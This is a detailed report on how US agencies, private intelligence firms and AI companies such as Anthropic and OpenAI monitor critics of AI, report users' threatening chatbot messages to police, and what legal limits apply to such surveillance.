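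Other phrases in the notice caused more alarm. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) quoted the department warning of liability for people who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power" and including "public demonstrations" among the activities at issue. Klippenstein, an independent journalist who often publishes leaked government documents, posted a copy of this one.

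Klippenstein told readers that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public must notify the government or risk arrest. This omits the condition, stated in the sentence Wiley quoted, that the person must be acting as an agent. That condition greatly narrows who is covered, so the notice largely restates two old laws, though in unusually broad and threatening language.

### Is the notice about AI?

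Klippenstein believes it is. He conceded that the department did not identify any protests, but wrote that "it's not hard to surmise who they're talking about". His main evidence is that Trump had begun attacking opponents of AI on social media two days earlier.

The People's Forum, a left-wing organization in New York, saw the same notice as an attack on people who oppose the war with Iran and the blockade of Cuba. It explained why in a letter that a Wisconsin activist group republished as *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026). It also based its argument on timing. House Republicans had subpoenaed the internal communications and financial records of The People's Forum and two other organizations a few weeks earlier.

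Both interpretations rest on the same kind of evidence, and neither writer quoted anything in the notice about their own movement. Wiley's lawyers read the notice as a reminder to clients and thought it might signal more enforcement, but did not connect it with protesters. The legal site Just Security called the announcement "unusual" when it introduced a discussion by Aaron and Hickey (2026), *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*

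The department most likely wrote a general warning that it could use against several groups. Opponents of AI may be among them, but the notice doesn't show that they are the main target, so Klippenstein's headline goes too far. A vague warning can still frighten people the department did not have in mind, and this one seems to have done so, since two unrelated movements each thought it was about them.

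### Trump's posts and the theory of Chinese influence

Trump's own words are less ambiguous than the notice, though Klippenstein read too much into them. On 14 September Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He added, "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" In another post he called people who say AI will destroy the world, or that data centers are bad for a neighborhood, "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause".

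In these posts, Trump accuses critics of disloyalty, and a president who commands the FBI should not describe people at a zoning hearing as revolutionaries. But in the passages that Klippenstein quoted, Trump said that China benefits from the opposition, not that China created it. In a third post, he said that the outburst was happening only because the United States was leading every other country. Klippenstein interpreted that as blaming a foreign country, and he may be right, but Trump didn't name one.

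In a post on 19 September, Trump wrote that "we will also be looking for BAD" and could do so with the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". Klippenstein took this as a threat to prosecute, but it could also mean that existing laws are enough to deal with harmful uses of AI. That is a common argument against new regulation, and it fits Trump's preference for voluntary measures.

Members of Congress have accused China much more directly. In June, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate "foreign influence efforts targeting the buildout of American AI infrastructure". He focused on Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing nonprofits in the United States. Cotton claimed that Singham's network had spent years producing content against American AI infrastructure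 and that the Chinese government was its "ultimate paymaster". A few days earlier, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee had asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centers.

If a foreign government is secretly paying American groups, the Justice Department should find out. But a network of left-wing nonprofits can't explain why opposition to local data centers is so widespread, least of all among Republicans. Klippenstein included David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, among the people promoting the theory. In the remarks he quoted, though, Sacks said only that banning data centers would help China win the AI race, which a person can believe without thinking that supporters of the bans are working for Beijing.

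Singham's network probably has the most to fear from the government of any part of the movement, because several of these documents apply to it at once. NSPM-7 directs the task forces to look at nonprofits, at Americans living abroad, and at Americans with close ties to foreign governments or "influence networks". Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) explains that the task forces are to pursue these groups under FARA and money laundering laws. FARA can treat even a US citizen as a foreign principal if he lives abroad, so prosecutors could argue that groups acting at Singham's request must register, even without proof that China paid him.

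An anonymous homeland security official told Klippenstein in 2025 that the government was examining Singham under NSPM-7. Cotton wrote his letter the following year, so the government's interest in Singham probably did not begin with AI. A town group in Ohio with no foreign donors is in a very different position.

### The FBI's watch list

The FBI also runs the government's terrorist watch list, which police and border officers can check when they stop someone. An agency normally needs a reasonable suspicion that a person is involved in terrorism to add them to the list. That requires less evidence than an arrest, but more than the Philadelphia center needed to write about a post.

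Boguslaw reported for Reason that the FBI was looking for AI tools to help with this work and flag Americans before they act. The aim fits NSPM-7, which calls for law enforcement to intervene before political violence happens. The search doesn't show that the FBI has such a tool, and the bureau would still have to decide whose data to feed into it.

The danger for critics of AI is the material such a tool might be trained on. If it were trained on every post in the Philadelphia bulletin as an example of extremism, it would flag fans of *Dune*. An analyst could correct its mistakes, but only if they had time to read each case and did not simply trust the score.

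### What has happened to the people in these reports?

There is no public record of a prosecutor charging anyone for criticizing AI or opposing a data center. Cotton complained in his June letter that the Justice Department had not charged any group in the network under FARA.

The Department of Justice has since announced two foreign-agent cases, neither of which it presented as being about protest. Its *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) describes an alleged scheme to surveil and gather information on a technology and defense company in Silicon Valley. Its *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) reports that on 1 December a grand jury charged a Chinese citizen whom border officers had encountered at Detroit's airport in September. The Russian case fits a policy from early 2025 that, according to Mayer Brown,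 limits criminal charges under these laws to conduct resembling espionage. Prosecutors who followed that policy could not charge someone merely for organizing a demonstration.

The congressional subpoenas are the closest thing to a penalty so far. The People's Forum, which Singham has helped to fund, is part of the network that Cotton accused over AI, and it has faced a demand for its records. But the group says the House was interested in its antiwar work.

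It is much harder to find out whether agents have questioned critics of AI or put any of them on a list. The government doesn't normally confirm who is on the watch list, and people named in a fusion center's report may never learn of it. The Steady State, a group of more than 415 former security officials, sued DHS in June for records on the department's monitoring of protest and political speech, as the group announced in *Lawsuit Seeks DHS Records on Tracking of Americans’ First Amendment Activity* (2026). Those records could show whether DHS names individuals, though the suit isn't specifically about AI.

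The protests against immigration agents suggest what might happen if the government decided to prosecute AI's critics. Inkstick reported that federal prosecutors had filed more than 100 cases over those protests and lost an extraordinary number of them, whereas fewer than 1 percent of federal criminal defendants were acquitted in 2024. That record should reassure people who fear prison, but even defendants who win have to find a lawyer and live with a federal charge for months.

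The monitoring has not visibly discouraged the movement as a whole. Voters restricted data centers in nearly every local measure in November, seven weeks after the notice, and activists protested outside Nasdaq later that month. But people vote in secret, so the results don't show whether some were afraid to object publicly, and the protest's turnout doesn't show who stayed away. The notice applied to "citizens and noncitizens", and an immigrant with a green card could reasonably decide that speaking at a hearing is too risky, even if no prosecutor would ever bring the case.

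### Did any of this depend on critical infrastructure status?

None of this collection depended on AI being designated critical infrastructure. The government had not made that designation when the Philadelphia center wrote its bulletin, when WIRED's documents came out or when the Justice Department published its notice. The foreign-agent laws do not refer to critical infrastructure sectors. Gripp said that his department's fusion center looks for threats to infrastructure, businesses, major events and communities, so its analysts could write about a data center whatever its legal status. Some data centers arguably belong to the information technology sector already, but nobody involved has cited that as a reason for collecting information on their opponents.

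Agencies are clearly interested in people who oppose AI, so Boguslaw has good reason to expect that some agencies would use a closer relationship with AI companies to learn more about these critics. But the police were already monitoring critics without a designation, which weakens his article's account of designation as the way to get government-approved monitoring.

Designation would matter more if it gave the police information they don't have. The Philadelphia analysts cited news stories, a journal article and DHS reports, none of which came directly from an AI company. A data center operator has camera footage, visitor records and the license plates of cars that stop outside its gate, and it may also buy reports on activists from private intelligence firms. An analyst who could match that material to an angry post would have a name and an address as well as a username.

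## How do AI companies and private intelligence firms watch critics?

Private intelligence firms are selling research on hostility to AI and data centers. Boguslaw reported on three of them in August 2026 but named no customers. Anthropic's security staff pay for alerts about protests and track people whose behavior worries them. Nobody has shown that they keep files on lawful critics, but Anthropic hasn't explained how they decide whom to track. In a separate practice, Anthropic and OpenAI scan users' conversations for threats of violence and report some users to the police. The known cases began with an alleged threat rather than criticism of AI.

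### What private intelligence firms offer

In his August article, Boguslaw described products from RANE Network, Kroll and Liferaft, firms that collect and sell information on threats to their clients.

In March 2025, RANE emailed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate transmission and sale of electricity, gas and oil, and offered a report on "rising anti-technology sector sentiment" among the public and governments. The report would cover the causes of this hostility, the role of misinformation and conspiracy theories, and the risks to supply chains. It would also advise technology companies on what to do. An energy regulator has little use for that advice, so RANE had probably reused text written for corporate clients.

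A researcher could answer all of RANE's questions without naming any activists. RANE's offer resembles a study of public opinion, although the question about misinformation suggests that RANE expected to find that critics had been misled.

In May 2026 RANE's analysts gave an hour-long webinar on the same subject. They listed artists worried about copyright, environmental groups, labor unions, people who had lost their jobs or feared losing them, and civil liberties campaigners. One analyst warned that some anti-tech and environmental groups had gone beyond protest to "violent extremism". That is true of a few. Radical environmentalists burned down buildings in the western United States in the 1990s and 2000s. But a client who heard about union pickets and arson in the same hour might start to see picketing as an early stage of arson. The analysts also recommended following "online chatter",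 because movements can grow quickly online.

In June, Kroll, the largest corporate investigation firm, advertised "risk intelligence" to data center operators on subjects including public controversy, labor tensions, activism and the visibility of executives. The advertising shows what Kroll thinks operators will pay for, but not what clients receive.

Liferaft, which belongs to the security company Securitas, came closest to surveillance. On 31 July it published a summary of several months of monitoring under the heading "Threats to AI Infrastructure and Executives". It had scanned thousands of posts on social media and forums for anger at AI executives, opposition to new data centers, and resentment of the resources they use. Liferaft warned that the posts were moving "from personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric". It said threat analysts watch for this shift because it "tracks with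 how movements organize".

Those categories are far too broad for a study of threats. The second would include most of the country, including a woman who writes that her town has enough data centers. Petition drives also need coordinated rhetoric. Boguslaw did not report that Liferaft had named anyone or passed names to a client, but a firm that collects thousands of posts normally has the usernames too and could look into individuals if paid to.

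His headline called these products "dossiers", a word that usually means files on particular people or groups. Nothing he quoted fits that description well. He may have seen more in the documents than he printed. RANE did not answer his requests for comment.

He also didn't say whether FERC replied to RANE. If the commission had paid for the report, that would be serious, and much more important than an unanswered sales email, because FERC rules on power supply disputes in which opponents of data centers may want to be heard.

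What Boguslaw suspects has a precedent. RANE bought the intelligence firm Stratfor in 2020. Hackers had stolen Stratfor's emails in 2011, and WikiLeaks published them. The emails described the firm's work monitoring critics of Dow Chemical, Coca-Cola and other large companies. They are too old to show how RANE works now, but they prove that corporations have bought this kind of monitoring.

In July 2026, hundreds of people marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI would kill everyone. Boguslaw wrote that this lawful protest met all three firms' criteria for a surveillance target. He's right that the criteria are that broad, but he offered no evidence that any of the firms had collected information on the marchers.

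### How Anthropic's security team follows protests

Anthropic is the only confirmed customer in Boguslaw's reporting. It buys alerts from a different company, Samdesk, which sells early warnings of events that could disrupt a client's work.

Two Anthropic security managers, Keon Ellison and Zach Melvin, discussed the service in a 2025 podcast with Samdesk's chief executive. The American Prospect quoted Ellison's account of an executive's trip to a major city the year before. Protest organizers had changed their start time because of a permit problem, and Samdesk alerted Anthropic roughly an hour ahead. Ellison said that without the warning, the executives "would have ran right into the heart of the disruption". His team chose another route and took the executive in through a hotel's service entrance.

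Boguslaw presented this as monitoring of activists who oppose AI, but in the passages he quoted, Ellison never said what the protest was about. The trip presumably took place in 2024, when protests against AI were small, so a demonstration big enough to need a permit and block a route could easily have been about something else. Ellison described tracking the event's time and place and didn't mention who attended. He was also speaking alongside the supplier's chief executive, a setting that encourages flattering stories about the product.

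Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports that the tech journalist Brian Merchant mocked Anthropic for needing a surveillance system to find the best service exit and avoid the public. His joke about how far AI executives keep from the people their products affect is fair, but a company needs much less information to avoid a crowd than to investigate the people in it.

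The job advertisement is better evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic was looking for an enterprise intelligence specialist, paid $180,000 to $230,000, to track and investigate threats "including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism, nation-state targeting of the AI sector". The work would include "deep-dive research" and gathering publicly available information on "specific threats, actors, and events".

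Anthropic's job advertisement listed activism among the threats it wants someone to investigate, and the passage Boguslaw quoted doesn't separate lawful from unlawful activism. A security department has reason to prepare for activists who chain the company's doors shut, as some have done at OpenAI. But the wording would also let the new employee research a woman who organizes peaceful marches. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by writing "unlawful disruption" instead. The advertisement only describes a job, so it can't show whom the team has investigated.

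### The "person-of-interest process"

The strongest evidence in the September article came from The Wall Street Journal. In July, Anthropic told the Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", which helps it notice early when someone's conduct is getting worse. The Journal reported that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to the police.

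This is surveillance in the ordinary sense, because Anthropic is systematically keeping information on identifiable people. Whether it is surveillance of critics depends on what Anthropic considers "concerning". Few people would object if the word covers only threats or repeated visits to an executive's home. If it also covers a series of angry but peaceful posts, Boguslaw's accusation is largely correct. Anthropic does not seem to have published a definition, and it didn't answer when he asked for comment.

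Some people were on the list before an incident, which suggests that the process works to some extent. It would be more reassuring to know how many others on the list never did anything. A company that tracked 20 people and later reported five of them would be using good judgment, but if it had to track 5,000 to find the same five, it would be monitoring a whole movement.

The Wall Street Journal also described the kind of incident that leads a company to keep such a list. On 15 April 2026, five days after the attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's house, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's building. He showed a guard an envelope with an executive's name on it and said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt. The man could have been dangerous, ill or trying to help, and a guard would want to know whether he had been there before.

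### Does the evidence support the headline?

The headline was *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*. The hiring makes "building" reasonable and the person-of-interest process justifies "surveillance", but the rest of the headline is harder to defend.

The word "predictive" comes from one of the managers on the podcast, who said the goal was "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management". He was describing an aspiration in industry jargon. Boguslaw called it a "pre-crime" approach, but did not quote anyone at Anthropic using that term. It comes from a Philip K. Dick story in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Common Dreams then applied the term to the advertised job, although nothing Boguslaw quoted from the advertisement resembles it.

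The only support for the stated purpose, "to monitor activists", is one word in a job advertisement and one protest on an unknown subject. The subheading of Boguslaw's article, as first published, made a stronger claim, that Anthropic "is using its capabilities against dissenters". But Samdesk is an outside supplier, and Boguslaw gave no example of Anthropic using its own AI models on activists.

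Most of what he described is ordinary for a large company. Corporate security departments commonly run operations centers, buy alerts, plan executives' routes, keep a list of people who have threatened staff, and warn employees about crowds. In early September, when the guards who patrol Anthropic's and OpenAI's campuses authorized a strike over pay, Anthropic emailed its staff that working from home was best. The guards were not campaigning against AI, so Anthropic's security team evidently pays attention to any large gathering near the office.

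Some companies have gone much further, sending people under false names to activists' meetings or compiling files on organizers who had threatened nobody. Boguslaw found nothing like that at Anthropic. But a common practice can still be harmful. Stratfor monitored critics of Dow and Coca-Cola, which were also ordinary large companies.

Boguslaw also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, because it had refused earlier in 2026 to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance. Rerouting one executive around a protest is very different from mass surveillance, so the contradiction is weaker than he suggested. Still, the public could expect a company that took such a public stand to say what limits it puts on its own investigators.

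In the September article, he also predicted in his own voice that critical infrastructure status would give frontier labs more access to federal intelligence and would "embolden these companies to shape how federal agencies view threats". He introduced the next part of the prediction with "It's not hard to imagine". In November he attributed a similar prediction to unnamed sources, and readers of that article had no way to tell that the idea was at least partly his own.

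His point about shaping the agencies' view is plausible, since Anthropic already reports individual threats to the police and keeps its own list of people it finds worrying. Officials who heard only the company's account would have trouble telling the dangerous people on that list from the merely annoying ones.

### When Anthropic reports what users type

Anthropic also has information that a normal company's security department lacks, because millions of people type private thoughts into its chatbot, Claude. Reading those conversations for threats is very different from watching a protest, because the user may have no interest in AI politics and Anthropic already has their email address and often their billing address.

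On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, obtained the police report and published the story on 4 September. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic banned the account and went to the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Standard that this was "our safeguards process working as intended". The man said he had been "just fucking around", and police had not arrested him by 4 September.

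Anthropic told officers that a man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", but it refused to show them his messages, citing company policy, Common Dreams reported. Boguslaw reasonably objected that the company had reported a person for what he wrote and then withheld it. Police can ask a judge for a warrant to get the messages, but until then they have only a name and the company's summary. The messages could show that the threat was worse than the summary suggests, or that it was obviously a joke.

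In December, Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarized The Standard's later review of police records, which found other such cases. Anthropic had reported threats against its staff to the San Francisco police at least nine times during the year. Five of the threats were made in conversations with Claude or the company's customer support. In all five cases, Anthropic gave the police identifying details, such as names, phone numbers and billing addresses, even when its security staff doubted that the threat was credible.

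One of the five users threatened on 29 July to take 20 pounds of C4 explosive to the San Francisco office that afternoon. Claude replied with the numbers for a suicide helpline and the emergency services. The afternoon passed without an attack. Anthropic reported the user the next day, and its analyst told police he did not find the threat credible.

Another was a customer in Oklahoma who had spent more than $1,000 on credits and couldn't get a refund or reach a human. In June he wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. Anthropic's security employee ran a background check, found a criminal history involving violence, and considered the threat credible, although the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man later told the Standard that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do" and said he still uses Claude.

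The timing in two of these cases suggests that Anthropic contacted the police partly to create a record. It would have called at once if it had expected a bombing that afternoon, and it would not have waited from Friday to Tuesday if it had believed a gunman was coming. The employee who reported the August threat said he wasn't worried for his own safety but wanted the incident documented. Such a record is a sensible precaution for the company because it helps if the same person returns. But it also means a police department has the user's name in connection with a threat that even the person reporting it may not have believed.

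None of this looks like a campaign against critics. The customer in Oklahoma wanted his money back. The user who threatened to bring explosives is a critic of AI, and told the Standard in November that the damage it does to people with "neurodivergent profiles is beyond egregious", but Anthropic had reported a bomb threat.

Anthropic also reports threats against other people. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) described the arrest of a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and a day later that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a team of people reviewed them and contacted law enforcement. She faces a felony charge over a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used AI like a "diary".

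At least once since then, Anthropic has been more willing to hand over a user's words than it was in San Francisco. After a man in South Korea threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude, the company gave the FBI his messages as well as his data, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). Police visited him and found no dangerous materials. It is unclear whether Anthropic had changed its policy or treated the case as an emergency.

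### The pressure to report

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic. He told the Standard that AI companies "face significant liability" if they stay silent and a crime follows. He said that as the companies "become more hated", they will feel more pressure to over-disclose, even though they know police should not be pursuing some of the people they report.

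AI companies have a stronger incentive to report a user than to stay silent. A company that fails to report a future killer may face lawsuits, hearings and terrible publicity. One that reports a man who was joking usually loses only a customer, and in the Oklahoma case it didn't lose him. The joker and the police bear most of the burden. Growing hostility to AI makes the imbalance worse, because more people will type angry messages about AI executives and the staff who read those messages will be more frightened.

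OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user, but the company's leaders decided against it because the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. The company banned the account. Eight months later, on 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed two family members at home, then five children and an educator at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Mother Jones (2026).

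OpenAI may well have applied its threshold correctly, since an attack eight months away is hardly imminent, but that is an argument against the threshold. A report might not have prevented the killings, because local police already knew about other worrying behavior by the same person. Still, employees who face the same decision now are more likely to remember Tumbler Ridge than a man in San Francisco who had to explain a bad joke to a reporter.

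Attacks on AI companies' staff also give the companies a reason to watch critics more closely. Three of Anthropic's known reports to the San Francisco police, from June, July and August, came after the firebomb and the intruder in its lobby. The timing suggests a connection, but Anthropic hasn't said that either incident changed how it decides what to report to the police.

### The companies' published rules

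Anthropic rewrote its disclosure clause in the middle of 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, published the old and new versions side by side. Under the policy dated January 2026, Anthropic could disclose personal data if it decided this was necessary "to protect the health and safety of you or any other person", among other reasons. The version that took effect on 8 July names law enforcement explicitly. It allows disclosure when Anthropic has a good-faith belief that sharing is reasonably necessary for one of four purposes:

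1. To comply with the law or an enforceable government request.
2. To "prevent serious harm to any person or to property".
3. To detect, prevent or address fraud or other illegal activity.
4. To enforce its terms, or to protect the rights, property, security or safety of Anthropic, its users or others.

Anthropic described the change in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* as adding "clarity" about when it may share data with third parties. That is mostly fair, because the old clause was also broad. The change covers only consumer accounts. Anthropic updated the policy again in September and kept the wording on serious harm.

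The new clause doesn't require the harm to be imminent or violent. Anthropic's terms would let it report someone who told Claude about a plan to block the gates of a data center, because that person would be describing illegal activity and perhaps a loss to property. No such report has become public. The clause would be harder to apply to a user who asked for help writing a speech to the zoning board, but Anthropic alone decides what it believes in good faith.

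Anthropic can volunteer a user's name to protect property, but it applies a stricter rule when police ask for it. According to its published policy, Anthropic does not give user information to governments without valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant, unless it believes there is an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death. It also promises to notify the user in most cases.

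OpenAI's two rules differ less. OpenAI told law enforcement agencies that its policy on government requests, in force since January 2026, requires legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. Al-Sibai quoted the rule OpenAI announced in 2025 for reports it makes on its own initiative. A small team reviews conversations by users who seem to be planning to harm others, and if it finds "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI may refer the case to the police. That rule would not cover damage to property. OpenAI has had strong reasons to loosen it since Tumbler Ridge, so the 2025 wording may no longer describe what its reviewers do.

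Google is the hardest company to compare because it does not appear to have published a threshold for reporting threats that people type into Gemini, its chatbot. In its terms for YouTube Kids, a video app for children, Google reserves the right to share a user's information on a similar "good-faith belief", for purposes that include complying with a law or an enforceable government request, according to ConductAtlas. That clause is standard and gives little information about Gemini.

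Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbots, did not think Anthropic should have stayed silent in San Francisco or Florida. He complained that people outside the company can't find out who decides whether to report a conversation, how quickly they decide, what threshold they use, or what happens to conversations that a reviewer reads but does not report. The last question is probably the most important for critics of AI. A reviewer might read a furious conversation about Amodei, correctly decide that it isn't a threat, and still give the user's name to the security team for its person-of-interest list. Anthropic has not said publicly whether it allows that.

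### What the transparency reports leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI publish how often governments ask them for user data. Governments can request "content", which is the conversation itself, or "non-content", which is other account information.

| Company | Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI | July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
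| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic | July–December 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The requests to OpenAI rose about elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 in its report for late 2024 to 794 in its *Trust & transparency* figures for early 2026. More people were using ChatGPT, and investigators had presumably learned that chats make useful evidence. The figures cover every kind of crime, so they can't show whether any request concerned a critic of AI.

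The companies don't agree to every request. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests it received but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic disclosed data for both content requests it received and seven of the 20 others.

These numbers leave out the reports that the companies make on their own initiative, which matter most here. Anthropic received no emergency requests in the second half of 2025, but it could have volunteered any number of users' names to the police in that period without the table showing it.

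Anthropic publishes other figures about its enforcement. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year and reversed 42,000 of those bans after 398,000 appeals. About one appeal in ten succeeded, so its safeguards clearly make some mistakes, but people have no similar way to challenge a report to the police. The company also published the number of reports it sent to the national clearinghouse for child abuse material, which was 15,079. Counting its reports of threats would be much less work, but the nine in San Francisco became public only because a local news site went through the police records.

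## What legal limits apply, and did they protect pipeline protesters?

US law protects critics of AI from punishment much better than from surveillance. The main rules on surveillance bind government agencies rather than companies, make exceptions for law enforcement, and are hard to enforce in court. They apply whether or not AI is designated a critical infrastructure sector. Energy has been one for more than two decades, during which the FBI and a private security firm collected information on people who opposed oil pipelines. Some of the FBI's language resembles the legal definition of critical infrastructure, but there is no good evidence that the designation caused the surveillance.

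### Suing over surveillance

The First Amendment protects criticism of AI companies, even when it is harsh or mistaken. It doesn't protect serious threats of violence, or speech that is meant to cause immediate lawbreaking and likely to do so. A prosecutor who charged a woman for speaking against a data center at a zoning hearing would almost certainly lose.

The amendment is much less useful to people whom the police only watch. During the Vietnam War, about 1,500 Army agents monitored antiwar and civil rights groups, and the Army kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Some of the Army's targets sued, arguing that the surveillance discouraged people from speaking. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), the Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. It held that feeling discouraged was not enough, and that they had to show the surveillance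 had caused, or was about to cause, a specific harm.

Under that ruling, a resident who stops attending hearings because a fusion center monitors them will have trouble getting a judge to consider her complaint. She would have a better case if an agency had used its file on her to deny her a job or stop her at the border, but she may never learn that the file exists.

Some lawsuits can get around Laird. In Hassan v. City of New York (2015), the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey let a group of Muslims sue over police surveillance that they alleged had singled them out for their religion. The court counted unequal treatment as a harm in itself. AI critics in Philadelphia could try a similar argument about their politics, though courts are generally more suspicious of religious discrimination. A suit for government records, like the one the Steady State filed in June,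 avoids Laird because anyone may request records.

New York City's police must follow the Handschu guidelines, a court-supervised settlement on investigating political activity that resulted from a lawsuit activists filed in 1971. Officers may attend public events, but may not keep what they learn there unless it relates to possible unlawful activity. The guidelines apply to the bureau that predicted unrest over AI. Most other police forces have no comparable rules.

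### Federal records of protected speech

The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closest to prohibiting what Boguslaw described. It bars a federal agency from keeping a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights unless a statute or that person authorizes it, or the record is pertinent to an authorized law enforcement activity.

That last exception is large. In a March letter to Congress, 17 state attorneys general explained that the act also exempts criminal law enforcement from many of its other requirements (New Mexico Department of Justice, 2026). Members of Congress accepted this exemption because they expected to pass a separate law on criminal justice databases, but they never did.

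Federal courts disagree about how long the law enforcement exception lasts. In Garris v. FBI (2019), the appeals court for the western states ordered the FBI to delete a memo about the editor of Antiwar.com because the memo was not pertinent to any ongoing law enforcement activity. The appeals court in Washington, DC, had ruled in 1996 that an agency can keep such a record if it was pertinent when the agency collected it. A peaceful organizer in San Francisco therefore has a better chance of getting an old FBI file deleted than one in Washington.

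The Privacy Act doesn't cover city police, state fusion centers or companies, so it doesn't apply to the Philadelphia fusion center that wrote about data centers.

### When the FBI can look into someone

The attorney general's 2008 guidelines for the FBI allow agents to open an "assessment" before they have evidence of a crime. An assessment needs an authorized purpose but no particular factual basis, according to Congress's auditor, GAO (2026). A full investigation needs facts or allegations that suggest a crime or a threat to national security, and agents conducting one can use any lawful method, including undercover operations.

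GAO described the methods allowed in an assessment as relatively unintrusive, such as searching public records. But the FBI's internal rulebook, which The Intercept (2017) published in full, also lets agents use informants, follow people (including by airplane), and in some cases issue grand jury subpoenas. The bureau says it usually closes assessments quickly if agents find too little to justify an investigation.

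Suppose a data center's security manager calls the FBI about a woman who organizes protests and has photographed the substation. The guidelines forbid agents to investigate her solely to monitor her speech. But they allow an agent to investigate whether she plans to damage the substation, even without evidence that she does.

The FBI has extra rules for "sensitive" inquiries, including those that involve political organizations. A bureau lawyer and a senior agent must review and approve each one, but the rules don't require more evidence of wrongdoing than other inquiries need.

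It is also hard to tell how often agents break the rules, because the FBI relies on its own staff to report violations of its assessment policy. The FBI told GAO that the resulting count is probably too low.

### What fusion centers can store

A federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, is stricter. It covers criminal intelligence databases that state and local agencies run with certain federal grants. An agency may add a person only if it has reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime. It may not store information about someone's political views or associations unless that information relates directly to criminal conduct. It must also review each entry within five years and either delete it or justify keeping it.

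A fusion center would clearly break this rule if it put everyone who spoke against a data center into such a database. But the regulation probably doesn't cover a bulletin about possible protests that names nobody, or many unverified tips. It also gives people no clear right to sue, so enforcement depends mostly on the Justice Department, which could withhold an agency's funding.

Suspicious activity reports have a looser standard. Guards, police and members of the public send these reports to fusion centers, and photographing infrastructure can be a reason to file one. The FBI visited James Prigoff, a photographer, after he tried to photograph a famous artwork painted on a gas storage tank in Boston. He and others challenged the standard, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2019. A resident who photographs a data center to show its size at a hearing could end up in the same system.

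### What AI companies can volunteer

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars the online services it covers from giving anyone the contents of a customer's messages unless an exception applies. The main exceptions are the customer's consent, protection of the company's own rights or property, and an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury.

Congress wrote the act with email and remote computing in mind, and it appears to be unsettled whether the act covers conversations with a chatbot. If it does, it is stricter about threats to property than Anthropic's privacy policy, which allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to anyone's property. If a user told Claude that he planned to cut a cable at another company's data center without endangering anyone, the act's emergency exception wouldn't apply, and Anthropic's own property wouldn't be at risk. Anthropic could still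 argue that the user consented to disclosure when he accepted its policy.

The federal act lets a company give account details, such as names and billing addresses, to anyone outside the government, but the company needs an exception to volunteer them to the government. It could therefore pass a customer's details to a private intelligence firm, which could pass them to the police. State privacy laws or the company's own promises might prevent it from giving the details to the firm.

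### Public posts, purchased data and private guards

Federal law doesn't prohibit the government from collecting information that people have already made public, as a legal scholar explained in The Conversation. This is the largest gap in the legal limits. The rules above may restrict what an agency can keep, but officers can read any public post about a data center without suspecting its author of wrongdoing.

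Posting under a pseudonym also protects people less than it used to. Just Security reported that researchers had used AI agents to match pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles. An analyst can also give a language model a set of posts and ask which people in them are likely to join a protest.

Agencies can also buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. In June 2026, in Chatrie v. United States, the court extended this requirement to much shorter periods, noting that even brief records could reveal a visit to a political rally. But federal agencies maintain that these rulings cover only data they compel a company to produce, not similar data they buy from brokers.

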